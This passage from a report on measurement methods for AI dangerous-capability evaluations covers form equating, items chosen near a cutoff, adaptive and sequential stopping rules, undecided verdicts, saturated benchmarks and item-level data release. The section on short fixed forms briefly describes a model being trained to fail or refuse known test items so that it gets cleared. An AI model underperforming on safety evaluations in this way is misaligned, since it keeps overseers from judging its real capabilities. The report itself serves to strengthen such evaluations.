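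In the earlier example with two 40-item forms, the items on form A had a difficulty of 0 and those on form B a difficulty of −0.5. A cut at an ability of 0 corresponds to 20 correct answers on form A and 25 on form B. A model with an ability of −0.25 averages 17.5 correct answers on form A and 22.5 on form B, below the cut on both. If the cut were 50% correct on both forms, the model would usually cross it on form B.

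In the worked case, equating leaves an 8% chance that the model's estimated ability falls below the cut, the same as stratification. A raw score on a random form has a standard error of 7 points. Near the cut, one logit of ability corresponds to 15.1 points, so that error is equivalent to 0.46 logits. When item difficulties are known, each item provides an average of 0.151 units of information, so 51 items provide 7.7 and the standard error is 1/√7.7, or 0.36 logits. The model's half-logit lead is 1.39 times that error, which gives the 8%. Both methods remove the variation caused by drawing an easy or a hard form, so an evaluator who has used one gains little from adding the other.

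The adjustment has its own error, which is large when few models have taken the forms. With ten anchors and 12 different models on each form, the estimated difference in difficulty between the two forms would have a standard error of about a third of a logit, which is most of the lead in the worked case. AI evaluators, unlike schools, can reduce this error by giving both complete forms to the same older models. With 12 models and 51 items per form, this would lower the standard error to about 0.15 logits.

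Anthropic's change from 42 to 45 tasks in its hard subset of SWE-bench Verified shows how equating could affect a real verdict. If the new form kept all 42 old tasks, they could serve as anchors. A model at the old cut solved 21 of them, so the equated cut on the new form is 21 plus the number of the three added tasks that such a model would solve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 21.7, so it would have crossed the equated cut if a model at the old cut had less than a 23% chance of solving each added task.

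Keeping a calibrated bank up to date is expensive. Evaluators have to replace items that have leaked into training data, and many models have to answer each new item to calibrate it. Truong and colleagues trained a model to predict an item's difficulty from its text, and report that this worked about as well as ordinary calibration at much lower cost. They also trained a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty. Both methods could help refill a bank, although experts would still have to check that a generated question about pathogens or hacking had the right answer and tested the intended skill.

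Officials may also find a cutoff in logits hard to interpret. The evaluator can publish it as a score for each form, such as 20 out of 40 on form A and 25 out of 40 on form B, along with the calculation that links them.

### Items chosen for the cut

A test with a single cut, such as a screening test, works best with items whose difficulty is closest to the cut. In the worked case, 51 items exactly at the cut provide 0.25 units of information each, or 12.75 in all. The standard error is then 0.28 logits, the model's lead is 1.79 standard errors, and the wrong-side rate is 4%. A bank of 400 items with a spread of two logits is large enough for this. If the cut is in the middle, the closest 51 items are all within about 0.3 logits of it, which is near enough to give the same rate.

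Independent errors in the difficulty estimates have little effect on the verdict. If the chosen items' true difficulties are scattered around the cut with a standard deviation of half a logit, the wrong-side rate is still about 4%. Shared errors are much worse. If every item is half a logit harder for the new model than the evaluator believes, the cut moves up by half a logit, and the model in the worked case is equally likely to land on either side of it. This could happen when the calibration models are all weaker than the new one or come from different developers. Jiang and colleagues also found in simulations that difficulty estimates are uncertain when a bank is calibrated on few models. Short forms selected from real safety benchmarks had mixed results.

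Selecting items by difficulty alone can also leave part of the threat model untested. If the items on acquiring a pathogen were all easy and those on growing it all hard, a form built around the cut could omit both steps. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of items for each step and choosing the most informative ones within it. This reduces precision only slightly. If the closest items for one step were two logits from the cut, and ten of the 51 items came from that step, the wrong-side rate would rise from 4% to 5%.

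A short fixed form is also easier to leak than a large bank. Leaked answers normally raise a model's score, which in a dangerous-capability test leads to needless restrictions. But a developer that wants its model cleared benefits from a low score and could train the model, deliberately or not, to refuse or fail the known items. Rotating forms from a private bank reduces both risks. *AusClinBench* publishes 30 of its 142 questions and keeps 112 private. Models scored slightly lower on the public questions (68.3%) than on the private ones (72.0%), so there was no sign that publication had helped them, but this comparison is not a proper test for contamination.

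### Adaptive and sequential tests

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses results from 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six general benchmarks. Its adaptive test picks the item most informative at the tested model's current estimated ability and updates that estimate after each answer, so weak models soon get easier items than strong models do.

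They tried the method on six models at 61 to 94 stages of training each. They measured instability by adding up the changes in a model's result from one stage to the next and dividing the total by the result's overall change. With 50 items per benchmark, instability was 19.1 for percentage scores on random items, 15.7 for ability estimates from random items, and 6.5 for the adaptive test. Most of the improvement came from choosing the items rather than from switching from percentages to ability estimates. The switch mattered more than item choice for predicting how a model would rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. The average error was 15.2 places for percentages, 11.1 for ability estimates from random items, and 8.8 for the adaptive test.

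The method also avoided faulty items, because an item with a wrong answer key tends to have low discrimination. In the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained on average 0.75 questions with known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive test.

She and Lin's results are less favourable. An adaptive test that assumed a single ability did worse than random questions on 50-question forms and had no real advantage until about 150 questions. The most informative questions may not be typical of the benchmark, so a statistical model has to predict the answers to all the others, and it predicts poorly if the agent has several distinct abilities. When She and Lin allowed for several, the average error on 100 questions fell from 2.92 to 1.97 points, the lowest of any method they tried at that length. They still chose stratified forms for regular use, because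 developers can run all the questions on a fixed form at once and compare versions question by question. An adaptive test needs each answer before it can choose the next question.

Calibration on weaker models is a particular problem for adaptive tests. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model quickly reaches those items, where the difficulty ratings no longer separate hard items from very hard ones. They recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models. This only partly helps a developer about to release the strongest model yet, although the problem matters less if the cut lies well within the range of older models.

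A verdict depends only on which side of the cut the model's ability falls, so the evaluator can keep all the items near the cut and adapt the length of the test instead. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method for deciding when to stop in the 1940s, for use in inspecting manufactured goods. In a simple version with items right at the cut, the evaluator subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones and stops when the difference reaches seven in either direction. For the model in the worked case, which has a 62% chance of answering each item correctly, this test takes 27 items on average and gives the wrong verdict 3% of the time. The fixed form takes 51 items and gives the wrong verdict 4% of the time. A model one logit above the cut needs about 15 items. A model exactly at the cut needs 49 on average and sometimes many more, so the evaluator should set a maximum in advance.

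The stopping rule must account for how many times the evaluator checks the result. If a model's true score is exactly at the cut, a single 95% interval wrongly excludes the cut 5% of the time. If the evaluator checks after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the interval excludes the cut, the error rate rises to about 14%. METR's protocol therefore requires a correction for early stopping. *AusClinBench* calls for more questions whenever the result is unclear, and acknowledges that this rule has no such correction and no maximum test length.

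### An undecided verdict

The designs described so far give every model one of two verdicts. An evaluator can also declare the result undecided when the confidence interval includes the cut. *AusClinBench* adopted this rule before testing any model, and its verdict on the leading model was undecided. After seeing results, the author raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, reasoning that one error in ten was too many for decisions about subsidies and vaccines.

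The leading model answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly. It needed at least 136 to meet the 95% standard. If the answer keys for two of those 127 questions were wrong, its whole interval would fall below the threshold and the verdict would change to a failure. Such errors are a real possibility because one general practitioner wrote all the keys and nobody has independently reviewed them.

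The answer key for one question had already proved wrong. It gave the minimum length of treatment after acute rheumatic fever from a 2017 article that a 2020 guideline had replaced, so 19 of 28 models lost credit for giving the current answer. Correcting the key raised the leading model's number of correct answers from 126 to 127. That cut the model's distance from the threshold from 3.0 to 2.3 points, which raised the number of questions needed to settle the verdict from about 205 to about 350.

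Adding questions reduces sampling error but not the error from wrong answer keys. If 2% of a large benchmark's answer keys were wrong, a model that answered 96% of the questions correctly would score about 94% and fail a 95% standard.

The table shows the effect of an undecided verdict in the worked case, using a 95% interval.

| Design of the 51-item form | Standard error (logits) | Wrong, two verdicts | Wrong, three verdicts | Undecided |
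|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, raw score | 0.46 | 14% | 0.1% | 81% |
| Random items, known difficulties | 0.36 | 8% | under 0.1% | 72% |
| All items at the cut | 0.28 | 4% | under 0.1% | 57% |

Wrong verdicts almost disappear, but most results for a model this close are undecided. A narrower interval leaves fewer results undecided but allows more wrong verdicts. With an 80% interval and all items at the cut, 31% of results are undecided and about 0.1% are wrong.

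The outcome then depends on what the developer does with an undecided result. If the developer treated it as a clearance, it would wrongly clear the model in the worked case 57% of the time on the best of the three forms, compared with 4% under a simple cut. Under METR's rule, the developer instead treats the model as above the threshold. That prevents nearly all wrong clearances, but a model half a logit below the cut would then face needless restrictions 57% of the time. A middle course is to give the model a longer or more realistic test. Anthropic did something similar on its long virology tasks, where a score between 50% and 80% called for further evaluation, although the width of that band did not depend on the sampling error.

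Many real results would be undecided under this rule. All six of Anthropic's clearances on the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified would be undecided with the widest interval given earlier, and the last two would be undecided even with the narrowest. Fixing the consequence of an undecided result in advance, instead of weighing the result with other evidence as Anthropic did, leaves a developer less room to interpret a close result in its own favour.

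### Banks with no items near the cut

Selecting items at the cut only works if the bank contains items of that difficulty. Many benchmarks are now saturated, with several models scoring close to the maximum. Suppose the items in a bank are on average three logits too easy for the cut, with a spread of one logit. A model exactly at the cut would score 93% on this bank. A model half a logit above the cut would get the wrong verdict about 20% of the time on a random 51-item form. Choosing the hardest 51 items from a bank of 400 would lower the error rate to roughly 8%, which is still twice the rate for a form made up of items at the cut.

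The lasting solution is to write harder items, but that takes time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looks for more information in existing items. When two models solve the same task, one may do it directly and the other only after many false starts. The researchers asked an AI judge to compare pairs of transcripts, which record everything a model did on a task, using only tasks that both models had solved. Older models of known ability served as reference points. From these comparisons, the researchers predicted how 16 newer models would do on harder items in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

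The average squared error was 0.26, less than a fifth of the error from saturated scores alone. That baseline was weak because it gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. A squared error of 0.26 means a typical error of about half a unit of ability. If the study's units are comparable to logits, a model half a logit above the cut would get the wrong verdict about 16% of the time. That error rate is a little lower than with a random form from the saturated bank and much higher than with a form that has items at the cut.

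The method was also unreliable when models changed in kind. It underestimated the abilities of the first reasoning models of early 2025 when it used models from late 2024 as reference points. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Underestimating a new type of model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a developer could clear the model as a result. The judge also needs to see the model's reasoning and tool use. In cybersecurity, hiding either one made the error three to four times as large, and some developers don't reveal their models' reasoning to outsiders.

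### Releasing item-level results

All these designs except simple repetition and longer random forms require knowing which models answered which items correctly, but most developers publish only the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item, the model's response, the score and the test conditions wherever this is legal and ethical. Its authors built OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

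Their analyses found problems that total scores had hidden. In one set of 1,000 simple deduction questions about which animals fear which, models' results fell into three groups, largely according to the correct answer, such as "sheep" or "wolf". The scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, not only on its ability to reason. On MMLU, some models that did well overall did worse than weaker models on certain items, which can indicate a faulty answer key. An evaluator building a test form around a cutoff score would want to remove such items first.

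Publishing test items makes them more likely to end up in training data. The paper still supports publication, arguing that developers can only filter out test items they know about and that outsiders need item-level data to investigate suspected contamination. It also suggests keeping some items private, limiting access to verified users, or releasing data after a fixed delay. It argues that the extra work is mainly converting, checking and uploading the responses, which already exist once a test has run.

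A more serious objection to releasing test items for dangerous capabilities is that difficult questions about making a pathogen more transmissible, together with their correct answers, could themselves help someone do it. Delaying the release would not make them safer. The models' responses may be just as hazardous as the questions.

A developer could instead publish the response matrix without the item text. Each item would have a code number, a general label for its place in the threat model, and a record of which models answered it correctly on each run. Outsiders could use this to estimate item difficulties and discriminations, equate two forms, draw thousands of random forms from the bank, and calculate the wrong-side and flip rates for any cut. The matrix would show which models know the most about a hazardous subject, but published total scores already show much of that.

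Outsiders could not tell from the matrix whether an answer key is right or whether an item is relevant to causing harm. Those checks require the item text, which a government institute or a vetted reviewer could examine under secure conditions. With the matrix and the review findings, an outsider could exclude the faulty tasks from a close result, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 21.7 out of 45, and calculate how often another set of tasks from the same bank would have reversed the verdict.
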